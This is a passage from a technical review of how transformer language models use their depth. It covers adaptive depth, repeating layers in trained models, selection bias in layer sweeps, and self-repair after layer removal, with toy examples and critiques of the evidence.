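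The results were clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task. In fully fine-tuned models, the right answer appeared in later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models. Fine-tuning only the attention blocks, through small additions to their weights, produced no such delay. With either kind of fine-tuning, though, patching showed that the models used more of the network for longer stories. Full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general ability, raising their perplexity on ordinary text above 1,000, from about 16 for GPT-2 Large. The fully fine-tuned models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which the more lightly tuned models could still solve.

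### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over many answer tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict even in the solution to a hard problem. A model that writes out its working can also spread the steps over many forward passes, so each pass needs little depth. Curth and colleagues looked only at the token where the model had to have the answer.

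The studies also define difficulty differently. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 differ in subject, style and length as well as difficulty, and any of these other differences could hide an effect of difficulty or create the appearance of one. The number of hops is a cleaner measure, apart from the problem with length.

Curth and colleagues found that pretrained models start moving information earlier when a story is longer. The models then use more layers, but the additional ones are early. A depth score based on average position would therefore stay level or even fall, and the threshold definitions of Hu and colleagues would not capture the change if the threshold did not move. Both studies could be right about pretrained models, since they differ in what counts as using more depth.

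Curth and colleagues checked this in part by computing, on their own stories, two of the earlier measures: the size of each layer's addition and its cosine similarity to the state. In pretrained models, the differences between easy and hard stories were small and inconsistent. In the fine-tuned models, cosine similarity differed clearly with the number of hops. Cosine similarity can therefore detect adaptive depth when the effect is strong, which suggests that any effect in pretrained models is modest.

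The findings still conflict on fine-tuning. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, and at first the later layers seemed to become more important. But when they examined single examples, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues used different models and a learning rate ten times higher. Their fully fine-tuned models lost the ability to predict ordinary text, so the training probably altered them far more. They suggest that the need to keep general language ability limits which layers a model can use for reasoning. If so, pretrained models may adapt little to difficulty partly because predicting ordinary text already occupies most of their layers.

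## Repeating layers in a trained model

Repeating layers in a trained model, unlike removing them, makes each token pass through more layers. If a 32-layer model runs layers 12 to 19 twice as a block, the output of layer 19 goes back into layer 12 after the first run, and each token makes 40 layer passes in total.

Repetition adds no weights, but if m of a model's N layers run twice, each token costs about

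(N + m)/N

times as much in use, which comes to 1.25 in this example. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, timed three models that each repeated a quarter of their layers, and found that every written token took 22–26% longer.

### What a gain can mean

A model might fail at a task because it runs out of layers before finishing the necessary steps. Suppose a model is asked where a book's author was born, and it identifies the author in layer 19 but can look up birthplaces only in layers 12 to 15. By then, the state has passed the layers that could use this result. Repeating layers 12 to 19 sends the state, which now includes the author, through the lookup layers again, so the model can find the birthplace. If repetition improves accuracy on such questions, the model may have had too few sequential steps.

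This works only if the whole block runs before any of it repeats. In some experiments, each layer instead runs twice before the next one starts. That takes the same amount of compute, but layer 12 never receives layer 19's output.

A gain from repeating a block doesn't prove that the model needed more steps, because running a block twice also usually makes its total addition to the state larger. If the model gave that block's output too little weight for some task, a larger addition would help even without an extra step. A researcher could test this by doubling the block's addition without running the block again.

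Repetition can also change how confident a model is. Sukthanker and Cameron searched for the repetition that most reduced Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity, and the best one lowered it by 17.1%. But the original model was already overconfident. Dividing its output scores by a constant, called the temperature, makes its predictions less extreme, and this lowered perplexity by 27.4% without any repetition. With each version at its own best temperature, perplexity was 12.2% higher with repetition than without it. Repetition also cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 68.2% to 59.2%.

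A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because repeated layers receive states unlike those they received in training. The harm from this may outweigh any benefit from the extra steps.

### Ng's seven layers

Several of the recent experiments follow a March 2026 blog post, *LLM Neuroanatomy*, in which Ng (2026) describes how he reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024 without training a model. He repeated seven of the middle layers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which adds about 9% to the compute per token. In a forum post under the name dnhkng (2026), *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he added that repeating a single layer did nothing and that repeating too many made the model worse. He suggests that training forms groups of layers that work only when kept whole.

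*LLM Circuit Finder*, a replication by xlayn, reported even larger effects. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on a logical deduction test from 0.22 to 0.76, or from 11 to 38 correct answers out of 50. Repeating three layers of Qwen2.5-32B improved a reasoning score by 17%.

A difference of 27 questions out of 50 is too large to be luck, but it may not reflect better deduction. If the questions had five options each, the intact model's score of 0.22 is about what guessing would produce, which is surprisingly low for a model of this size. The model may have failed for a reason unrelated to deduction, such as giving its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. Blog posts and code repositories are weak evidence on points like this because no reviewer has to check the scoring or ask about failed attempts.

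*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) also provides some academic support for repeating layers. It tested models with repeated self-attention layers, with and without fine-tuning, on a range of language tasks. Repeating the initial layers once or twice often improved performance significantly. Attention moves information between tokens, so the models may have benefited from more chances to do this early on. But this result doesn't directly corroborate Ng's, because he repeated whole layers in the middle of the network.

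### Picking the best of 3,240 blocks

An 80-layer model has 80 blocks of one layer, 79 blocks of two consecutive layers, and so on down to a single block of all 80. That makes 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks that a researcher could repeat. If she tries them all and reports the best score, some of the gain will be due to luck.

Suppose the intact model gets 25 of 50 questions right, and repeating a block never makes it better at the task but reverses the outcome on ten random questions. For any one block, the chance that the model had originally got all ten wrong is about 1 in 3,100. In a sweep of all 3,240 blocks, about one should therefore raise the score from 50% to 70% by chance.

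The remedy is to choose the block using one set of questions and report its score on another. In the imaginary case above, the winning block would on average show no gain on fresh questions. Ng's leaderboard scores avoid the problem to the extent that he chose his block using other questions. The problem is harder to dismiss for *One Layer, +12%*, an informal report by Austin's Nerdy Things. *One Layer, +12%* tests 667 configurations on small models, and its headline result comes from repeating a single layer, where Ng found no effect. Small models may differ from large ones in this respect, but the best of 667 scores would probably look good even if they didn't.

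Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, give two examples of selection bias. They chose blocks by average score on 16 tasks, then tested the best-scoring ones on about 14,000 MMLU questions. Repeating layers 8 to 11 of Qwen3-0.6B raised the 16-task average by 1.33 points but lowered the MMLU score by 1.21. Repeating layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-1.7B raised the average by 0.92 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.38. Gains of about a point are common in this literature, so a bias of this size could account for many of them.

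A method has many more options when it can pick different layers for each question. Sukthanker and Cameron cite two such methods, CoLa (2025) and its successor PoLar (ICML 2026), which decide for each input which layers of a trained model to skip or repeat. A gain from such a method means less if the search uses the correct answer to choose the layers. Suppose a question has four answer choices, and each of 16 paths through the layers leads to a random one. For 99% of such questions, at least one path will be right, and a search that checks each path against the answer key will find it.

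Such a search could show that a successful path exists, but not that the model needed that path or that anyone could have picked it without the answer key. A fair control would draw 16 answers from the unmodified model and likewise count the question as solved if any is right. If a method chooses the path from the question alone, and its designers trained it on other questions, an ordinary comparison with the unmodified model is enough.

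### Repeating in smaller steps

Chen and colleagues set out to explain why plain repetition usually does harm, and to find a gentler version. They treat a block of layers as one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Write g(x) for the state that the block produces from the state x, and F(x) = g(x) − x for what it adds. The block then computes

g(x) = x + F(x)

This has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the equation dx/dt = F(x) on a computer. Euler's method repeatedly moves from x to x + h·F(x), where h is a short time step, recalculating F(x) at each step. An ordinary run of the block corresponds to one step with h = 1.

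Running the block K times moves the state on to time K, but training prepared the later layers for states at time 1. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the total time at 1 and divide it into K smaller steps:

x ← x + (1/K)·(g(x) − x)

Suppose the state is a single number, currently 1, and the block adds half of its input. One ordinary run gives 1.5. Running the block twice gives 2.25, far from anything the later layers normally receive. Damping halves what each run adds, so two runs give 1.25 and then 1.5625, which is close to the usual 1.5. In their main recipe, Chen and colleagues also average this result with the block's ordinary output to bring it even closer.

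Damping clearly limits the harm from repeating layers. In a small Qwen3 model, running a block four times without damping lowered the 16-task average by about 10 points and raised perplexity on one text-prediction test from about 13 to 1,054. Sukthanker and Cameron found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B. Repeating seven of its 36 layers without damping cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.3% to 54.0%, whereas with damping, accuracy changed by no more than it ordinarily varies between runs.

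The gains were small. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, damped repetition raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 57.1% to 59.8%. On GPQA-Main, a set of 448 difficult science questions, it added 2.0 points, or about nine more correct answers. Across 45 model-benchmark pairs, Chen and colleagues count 27 gains of more than 0.3 points, 12 smaller changes in either direction and 6 losses.

The paper presents these 45 results as coming from one fixed recipe with no tuning for individual pairs, but an appendix describes a search for each pair over the block's position and width, the number of runs and the method of combining them. The search covered about 720 combinations, or 16 for each pair. The listed settings vary, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct repeating layers 15 to 18 for most benchmarks but layers 11 to 14 for two others. Choosing the best of 16 attempts for each pair would probably give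 mostly positive results even if damped repetition did nothing.

A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is cleaner, because the researchers chose the block in advance, based on a pattern in other models. With two damped steps, scores rose on 8 of 19 tasks, by at most 1.14 points. The paper lists only results where this setting or one alternative raised the score, and even among these, the score on one set of science questions fell by 1.51 points.

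The differential-equation account also has a weakness, because a more accurate solution is not obviously what the later layers need. In the example with a single number, the exact solution at time 1 is about 1.65. Two half-size steps come closer to that than one full step does, but training prepared the later layers for 1.5. Chen and colleagues also tried several standard methods that are more accurate than Euler's when the equation is smooth. All did worse than damped Euler steps, and the researchers conclude that the repeated block doesn't behave like a smooth equation.

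A simpler explanation is that damping helps because it keeps the state near its usual value. Chen and colleagues trained a tiny network to illustrate their idea, and its results fit this explanation. Its average error was 0.015 without repetition, 0.36 with two damped steps and 2.88 with two plain runs. Damping therefore avoided most of the harm, but repetition still made the network worse. The harm from plain repetition also seems to depend on how much of the model is repeated. Running four layers of Qwen3-1.7B twice without damping improved the 16-task average by 0.51 points, almost the same as the 0.55 from two damped steps.

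Damped repetition is an awkward test of depth. It adds sequential computation, since each small step starts from the result of the previous one, but damping the steps enough to protect the later layers also limits how much the extra computation can change the state. A small gain may mean that more steps are of little use, or that the damped steps were too small to have much effect.

### Small models, large models and where the gain comes from

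*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes a way to choose which blocks to repeat without a sweep. The method runs 10 to 50 short texts through a model and measures how much each layer changes the state. It favours early blocks where the size of the change settles, and late blocks where the change is unusually large. Panuganti then repeated the chosen layers in six models and tested each on 250 questions about maths, logic, causes and dates.

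| Model | Parameters | Intact | With repetition | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

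Panuganti concludes that repetition consistently helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. The evidence for a threshold is weak. If repetition changed the outcome on 50 of the 250 questions, chance alone would typically shift the score by about 2.8 points in either direction. In that case, only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain, and Mistral's loss is borderline. The intact models' scores are also odd, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model beating the 7.6-billion-parameter one by nearly ten points. Responses were mostly scored by whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the output, so differences in how models phrase their answers may have affected the results.

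If the pattern is real, having too few layers doesn't fully explain it. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models both have 28 layers, yet one gained slightly and the other lost slightly.

Ng's result is also evidence against a general rule that repeating layers makes large models worse, since his model had 72 billion parameters. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Panuganti tested nothing above 7.6 billion parameters in this experiment. Ng also repeated seven middle layers, whereas Panuganti mostly recommends repeating three to five layers in the first quarter of the network. Whether repetition helps or harms a large model might depend on which block is repeated.

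The effect of repeating layers also depends on the test. On a short reasoning test, repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct raised its score from 29.4% to 70.6%, the best result of 12 configurations. The percentages Panuganti reports for this kind of test are multiples of 1/17, so the model probably went from 5 right answers to 12 out of 17. On the 250 questions, the same model lost 5.6 points with repetition. Panuganti suggests that repetition improves particular reasoning skills while disrupting other skills, such as following instructions. Luck on a short test would produce much the same pattern.

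The studies disagree about which layers to repeat. Chen and colleagues found the best blocks near the middle of most models. Sukthanker and Cameron found the same in Qwen3-8B, where even damped repetition of blocks starting in the first seven layers ruined the model. But in Qwen3.5 models that had not yet had post-training (the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model), they found the best block at the very start. Panuganti reports that moving a block by one layer can erase the gain, whereas Chen and colleagues found that 13 of the 16 four-layer blocks they tried in Qwen3-4B improved the average score. Sharp sensitivity to position could mean that a few layers do a specific job, but a noisy test would also produce it, by giving neighbouring blocks quite different scores by chance.

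### Comparing a loop with its unlooped twin

Sukthanker and Cameron tested whether a loop still helps once the model has trained with it. Their test was partly motivated by a result from Qwen3-8B, where adding a damped loop without training raised accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 88.7% to 92.0%. They trained the looped model on 33 million tokens and gave an unlooped copy the same training. Both improved by about the same amount, and the looped model scored within one point of the unlooped one on every benchmark. Light training without a loop therefore produced most of the gain that the loop had seemed to add, so the original gain was poor evidence that the model lacked depth.

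They propose that a loop should pass two tests. The looped model must beat the same model without the loop, which has the same number of parameters. It must also beat the best unlooped alternative that uses no more compute at inference, such as the unlooped model allowed to write longer answers. The first test is more relevant to depth because it compares more layer passes with fewer while keeping the number of weights equal. A loop could pass that test and still be a poor use of compute.

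The main experiments used Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, which learned to reason at length during post-training. Each looped model and its twin trained on 100 million tokens of written reasoning in the short fine-tune. Other runs used 400–464 million tokens, or a lighter fine-tune followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. These loops ran the repeated layers again in full, unlike the damped loop in Qwen3-8B.

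| Model | Training with the loop | Benchmarks averaged | Unlooped twin | Looped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 44.2% | 48.3% | <0.001 |
| 4B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| 9B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| 4B | Light fine-tune, then reinforcement learning | 3 | 65.1% | 66.3% | 0.42 |
| 9B | Light fine-tune, then reinforcement learning | 3 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 0.86 |
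| 4B | Long fine-tune | 5 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0.98 |
| 9B | Long fine-tune | 5 | 67.6% | 66.3% | 0.16 |

Only the 0.8B model gained, and it did so in all four repeats of the training. None of the 4B or 9B results shows a significant gain. The long 4B fine-tune also had four repeats, but the others had only one or two.

The larger models might have failed to benefit because they never learned to use the second pass. To address this, Sukthanker and Cameron trained the 4B model with an objective that rewards it when two passes make the right answer more likely than one. When they did this after post-training, the model's average accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 60.3% for a control without the loop, but when they did it before post-training, the model and the control were about equal. Either more passes don't help the 4B model on these tasks, or this training wasn't enough to teach it to use them.

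### Answers that never finish

Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach the output limit without giving an answer. After the short fine-tune, the unlooped 0.8B model finished 72% of its GSM8K answers and the looped one finished 76%. A loop that helps a model finish will raise its score even if it doesn't improve the reasoning.

The researchers therefore used a rule called budget forcing, which ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model has room to answer. The rule raised the unlooped 0.8B model from 44% to 54%, well above the looped model without it. Applying the rule only to the unlooped model would therefore have made the loop look useless. With the rule applied to both, the looped model scored 57.3%, compared with 54.8% for the best unlooped run that used no more compute. With three times as much training data for both, the scores were 64.1%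 and 60.2%.

This is good evidence that the 0.8B loop does more than help the model finish. Even without the rule, the looped model was more accurate on the GSM8K problems that both models finished (79.1% against 75.6%). However, with forced endings on both models and the original amount of training, the gain appeared on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. The gain also shrank and was no longer statistically significant at the standard writing limit when the researchers reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer, although they checked this in only one training run.

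### Could the benchmarks have shown a gain?

A null result means little if the tests are too easy to show an improvement. The 4B model already solved about 90% of GSM8K, but it solved fewer than half of the problems in both AIME, a high-school maths contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher on these two tests, so there was room to improve.

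Sukthanker and Cameron also estimated how large a gain the loop should have produced. In the long fine-tune, the loop multiplied compute per token by 1.29. The 9B model has about 2.25 times as many parameters as the 4B model, and so uses roughly 2.25 times the compute, and it scored 7.9 points higher on average. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, the loop's share should be

(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points

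The measured effect in the 4B model was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.1, so the experiment could have detected a gain of 2.5 points. The researchers call the estimate rough because it is based on a line through only two models.

The estimate is also limited as evidence about depth, because the 4B and 9B models both have 32 layers. The 7.9-point gap between them therefore comes from greater width and other differences, not from extra layers. The comparison shows that benchmark scores improve with a bigger model of the same depth, but not whether they would improve with more sequential steps. The 4B model may already have enough layers for these problems, particularly since it can write out its reasoning. A loop might still help it on questions that it must answer without writing anything first.

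The gain at 0.8B is equally hard to explain. That model has 24 layers, and the loop gave it 30 layer passes, close to the 32 that the larger models make without a loop. It may have improved because 24 layers are too few and about 30 are enough. But the 0.8B model is also narrower and has far fewer weights, and more computation of any kind might help it. Sukthanker and Cameron leave the reason open. Running the same experiment on models of about 0.8 billion parameters with different numbers of layers would help settle the question.

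### Longer training through the loop

The short and long fine-tunes used at most half a billion tokens, while successful conversions of ordinary models into looped ones have used tens of billions. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore continued pretraining the 0.8B and 4B models, with and without a loop, for up to 5.2 billion tokens of web text and maths. The second pass began to lower the looped models' loss on new text within 50 million tokens. From about 0.5 billion tokens onwards, the looped models had a slightly lower loss than the unlooped ones at both sizes. The null results at 4B may therefore be partly due to how briefly those models trained with the loop.

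The looped model's advantage was too small to justify the extra training compute. After 5 billion tokens, the unlooped 0.8B model would have needed 1.18 times as much text to match the looped one, but the looped model had used about 1.25 times as much compute, measured in layer passes. An unlooped model of the same size trained on 1.25 times as much text outperformed the looped one.

The researchers then gave the 0.8B models the same short fine-tune as before. The looped model scored 37.6% and its twin 31.6%, a wider gap than without the continued pretraining, but both scores were lower. The continued pretraining had harmed both models, probably because of its mix of text, but it had harmed the looped model less. Part of the looped model's six-point lead therefore reflects this smaller loss rather than an ability to carry out longer chains of steps.

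## How joint training limits these interventions

Training adjusts all of a transformer's layers together. Each step changes layer 20's weights, for example, based on what layers 1 to 19 currently supply and how later layers currently use its output. Over many steps, each layer's weights come to suit the layers around it. Layer 21 may depend on layer 20 having linked a pronoun to the right noun, or just on its input having a typical size. Ordinary training never prepares layer 21 for an input that lacks either.

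Removing layer 20 from a 32-layer model produces a model that no training run would have produced. The weights of layer 21 still suit a state that has passed through layer 20, whereas training a 31-layer model from the start would have given every layer different weights. Repeating a layer has the same limitation, because on its second pass the layer receives a state that already contains what it added on the first. Damping the repetition keeps the state closer to normal, but the weights were still trained for a single pass.

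### Two toy networks

Two tiny networks show how misleading single removals can be. Each has two layers, and its state is a single number, h.

In the cooperation network, the state starts at 1, layer 1 adds 2, and layer 2 adds max(0, h − 2), where h is the state it receives, so layer 2 changes the state only if h is above 2. In the backup network, the state starts at 0, layer 1 adds 1, and layer 2 adds max(0, 1 − h), which is the amount by which h falls short of 1.

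| Layers that run | Cooperation: final state | Backup: final state |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Only layer 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Only layer 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

The cooperating layers change the state by 3 in total. Removing layer 1 reduces this change by 3, and removing layer 2 reduces it by 1. These reductions add up to 4, more than the total, because the last unit requires both layers and is counted in both removals. In the backup network, removing either layer alone has no effect, but removing both reduces the change by 1. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer is needed.

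The cooperation network also shows why removing layers can't determine how many layers a task requires. Removing either of its two layers causes an error, but a single layer that adds 2 + max(0, h) would produce the same final state as the full network from every starting value. Training a one-layer network on this task could therefore succeed. The removals correctly show that the two-layer network uses both layers, but it does so only because training happened to divide the computation between them.

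Repeating a layer can mislead in a similar way. Running layer 1 of the backup network twice gives a final state of 2 instead of the correct value of 1. A network trained with two passes through layer 1 could have learned to add ½ on each pass.

### Off-distribution states

Removing a layer takes away what it adds to the hidden state and also gives later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training. Only the first effect helps show whether the model needed the layer's result. In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the unfamiliar inputs are a key cause of the damage, and they tried to correct those inputs without retraining the model.

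They put a simple correction in place of each removed layer:

corrected state = h + hA + b

A linear regression on a few hundred sample texts fits the matrix A and the vector b to predict the removed layer's addition from the state h. All other weights stay the same. Bahri and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models, using six different rules to choose them, and the correction raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks in 22 of the 24 cases. The gain was usually a few points or less. The largest was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 71.0% intact, 43.3% after layers were removed from the deep end, and 59.1% with the correction. In the worst case, the correction lowered the accuracy of a pruned Vicuna-7B from 55.3% to 50.9%.

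These gains don't show how much of the damage came from unfamiliar states, because the correction also supplies part of what the missing layer would have added. In the cooperation network, a correction that always adds 2 in place of layer 1 would restore the final state completely, but it would do so by performing layer 1's entire computation.

Rescaling is a more limited repair because it can't restore information that a deleted attention block would have moved between tokens. *Hopscotch* (2025) tests it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several attention blocks removed, measuring a statistical distance between the model's usual states and its altered ones. Rescaling reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.11 at layer 19 and from 0.62 to 0.40 at layer 28, but made almost no difference at layer 4 (0.35 and 0.34). Differences in scale therefore explain only some of the shift, and much of it remains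 after rescaling.

An unusual state can be harmless. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. They studied interventions on parts of a state, but the distinction also applies to layer removal. In one of their constructed examples, a normally inactive pathway produces exactly the behaviour that the experimenter predicted. After layer removal, a model may therefore keep a behaviour by producing it in a way that it normally doesn't, or lose it only because the remaining layers receive unfamiliar input.

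### The history of self-repair

In self-repair, later components change in a way that offsets the loss of an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family by measuring each layer's importance in two ways (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

One measure was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred next token. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) The other was the total effect, which is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large if the replacement also disrupts later layers.

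After the researchers knocked out an attention layer, later components partly compensated for the loss. Another attention layer a little further on often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had trained without any form of dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, sometimes whole layers, during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such robustness from dropout.

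Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and knocking it out lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. Self-repair appeared across several model families and sizes, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another.

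Part of it came from normalisation. Before computing its scores, a model divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's size. Knocking out a head usually shrinks the state, so the model divides by less, which magnifies everything that remains. With S as the divisor before the intervention and S′ as the divisor after it, and no other component responding, the result is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

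Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets nearly 40% of the loss without any compensation from later layers.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They describe this figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of self-repair in others, but the two shares can differ. For example, if self-repair offset 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation offset 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

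They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response to the head, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They thought it unlikely that any single mechanism explained all of self-repair.

### Counterweights that were there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say the components that seem to respond to damage were already counteracting the damaged component in the intact model, and the intervention only releases this opposition.

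To test the idea, the researchers gradually varied a component's signal. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in a single attribute, one true and one false, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. They set the activity of these neurons to various doses, written λ. A neuron has its normal value at λ = 1, its value from the other statement in the pair at λ = −1, and the midpoint at λ = 0, which doesn't distinguish between the two statements.

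They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict at each dose. A unit that switches on only in an emergency would contribute the same amount until the signal fell below some level, and then more. A standing counterweight would change steadily:

contribution = own + γ · λ

"Own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the dose, and a negative γ means the unit counteracts the signal. γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units and was negative for 52 of those. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two others, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. One unit in Gemma-2-9B-it lowered the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 in normal use and raised it by 1.1 when the signal was fully reversed.

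Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units for which Ahmad and colleagues calculated it. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, who knocked out a whole head and measured a single token's score, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons and measured the gap between the scores for "true" and "false".

This is good evidence against an emergency switch in this task, but weaker evidence against backup in general, because backup can also follow a straight line. In the backup toy network, if layer 1 adds λ instead of 1, layer 2 adds 1 − λ, which is a line with a slope of −1. However, the toy layer adds nothing in normal use, whereas most of the counterweights were opposing the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues selected their units for their association with words such as "true" and "false", and tested one kind of question with a one-word answer.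 They found the same linear pattern in seven of ten attention heads in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, but it may not hold for whole layers or longer answers.

The meaning of a small loss after removing a layer depends on whether later layers were already cancelling its output or start replacing it after the removal. If they were already cancelling 70% of its contribution, the model was getting only the remaining 30%, and the small loss is a fair measure of the layer's net value. If a later layer takes over the removed layer's computation, the model still needs that computation despite the small loss. Removing the suspected backup layer as well would help distinguish the two cases.

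### What patching and removal measure

Patching a state or output from one prompt into another measures something different from removing it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this in an idealised model where several components each add a number to a score whose sign determines the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while removing it changes the score by its whole contribution on the current prompt, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

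A version of Khemais's construction has three components. Each contributes +1 on prompt A and −½ on prompt B, and the rest of the network contributes +½ on both, so the total scores are 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and flips the answer, which makes each component seem decisive. But each also seems unnecessary, because removing any one from B raises the score only to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. Removing all three flips it. This pattern looks like self-repair, although no component in the example responds to any other.

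Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching one site flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but editing the weights to delete the same site's contribution left 57% of answers correct. A larger removal can also cause different errors rather than more of the same ones. In another of these networks, deleting part of one attention head made the model misread 93% of prompts in one format while it still read the other format correctly. Deleting part of the same layer's feed-forward block as well reversed the pattern, and the model misread 98% of prompts in the other format.

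The idealised model ignores how one component's output changes what later components compute, and its predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew. Across 39 combinations of deleted components, the rank correlation between interaction size and prediction accuracy was −0.83. The theory still gives a reason not to treat patching and layer-skipping as interchangeable. Curth and colleagues patched states between two versions of a story, which measured only what differed between the versions. This would miss anything a layer does equally for both, although skipping that layer could still ruin the answer.

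### The connected component

If single removals miss cooperation and backup, an experimenter can remove layers in every combination. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, use such combinations to isolate what a group of layers produces only when all of them run. For a group T, let F^S(h) be the state that results from starting at h and running only the layers in the subset S, in their usual order. The connected component is

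U_T(h) = Σ over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F^S(h)

where |T| and |S| are the numbers of layers. For two layers, this is the result of running both, minus the results of running each alone, plus the starting state. The toy networks give

cooperation: 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 = +1

backup: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

With two layers, U is also the change layer 1 causes in what layer 2 adds. The cooperating layer 2 adds 1 if layer 1 has run and 0 otherwise, and the backup layer 2 does the reverse. If the layers worked independently, U would be zero.

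Kim and Lim applied this to seven models with 16 to 32 layers (five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B), using text from Wikipedia. For every group of two to six adjacent layers, they divided the length of U by the length of the last layer's actual addition. They then compared this ratio across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The ratio grew in all 35 combinations of model and group size, by factors of 1.6 to 64. In Pythia-1.4B, it began to grow after about 2 billion tokens.

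The researchers then tested whether the connected component affects predictions by subtracting it from the state immediately after the group's last layer and running the rest of the model. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the connected component raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases.

| Model | Ratio for pairs, early → late in training | Ratio for groups of six, early → late | Perplexity multiplied by, groups of three: component / random | Perplexity multiplied by, groups of six: component / random |
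|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 8.2 / 2.8 | 19.8 / 9.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 809 / 2.0 | 1,253 / 898 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 19.8 / 7.8 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.05 | 1.8 / 1.2 |

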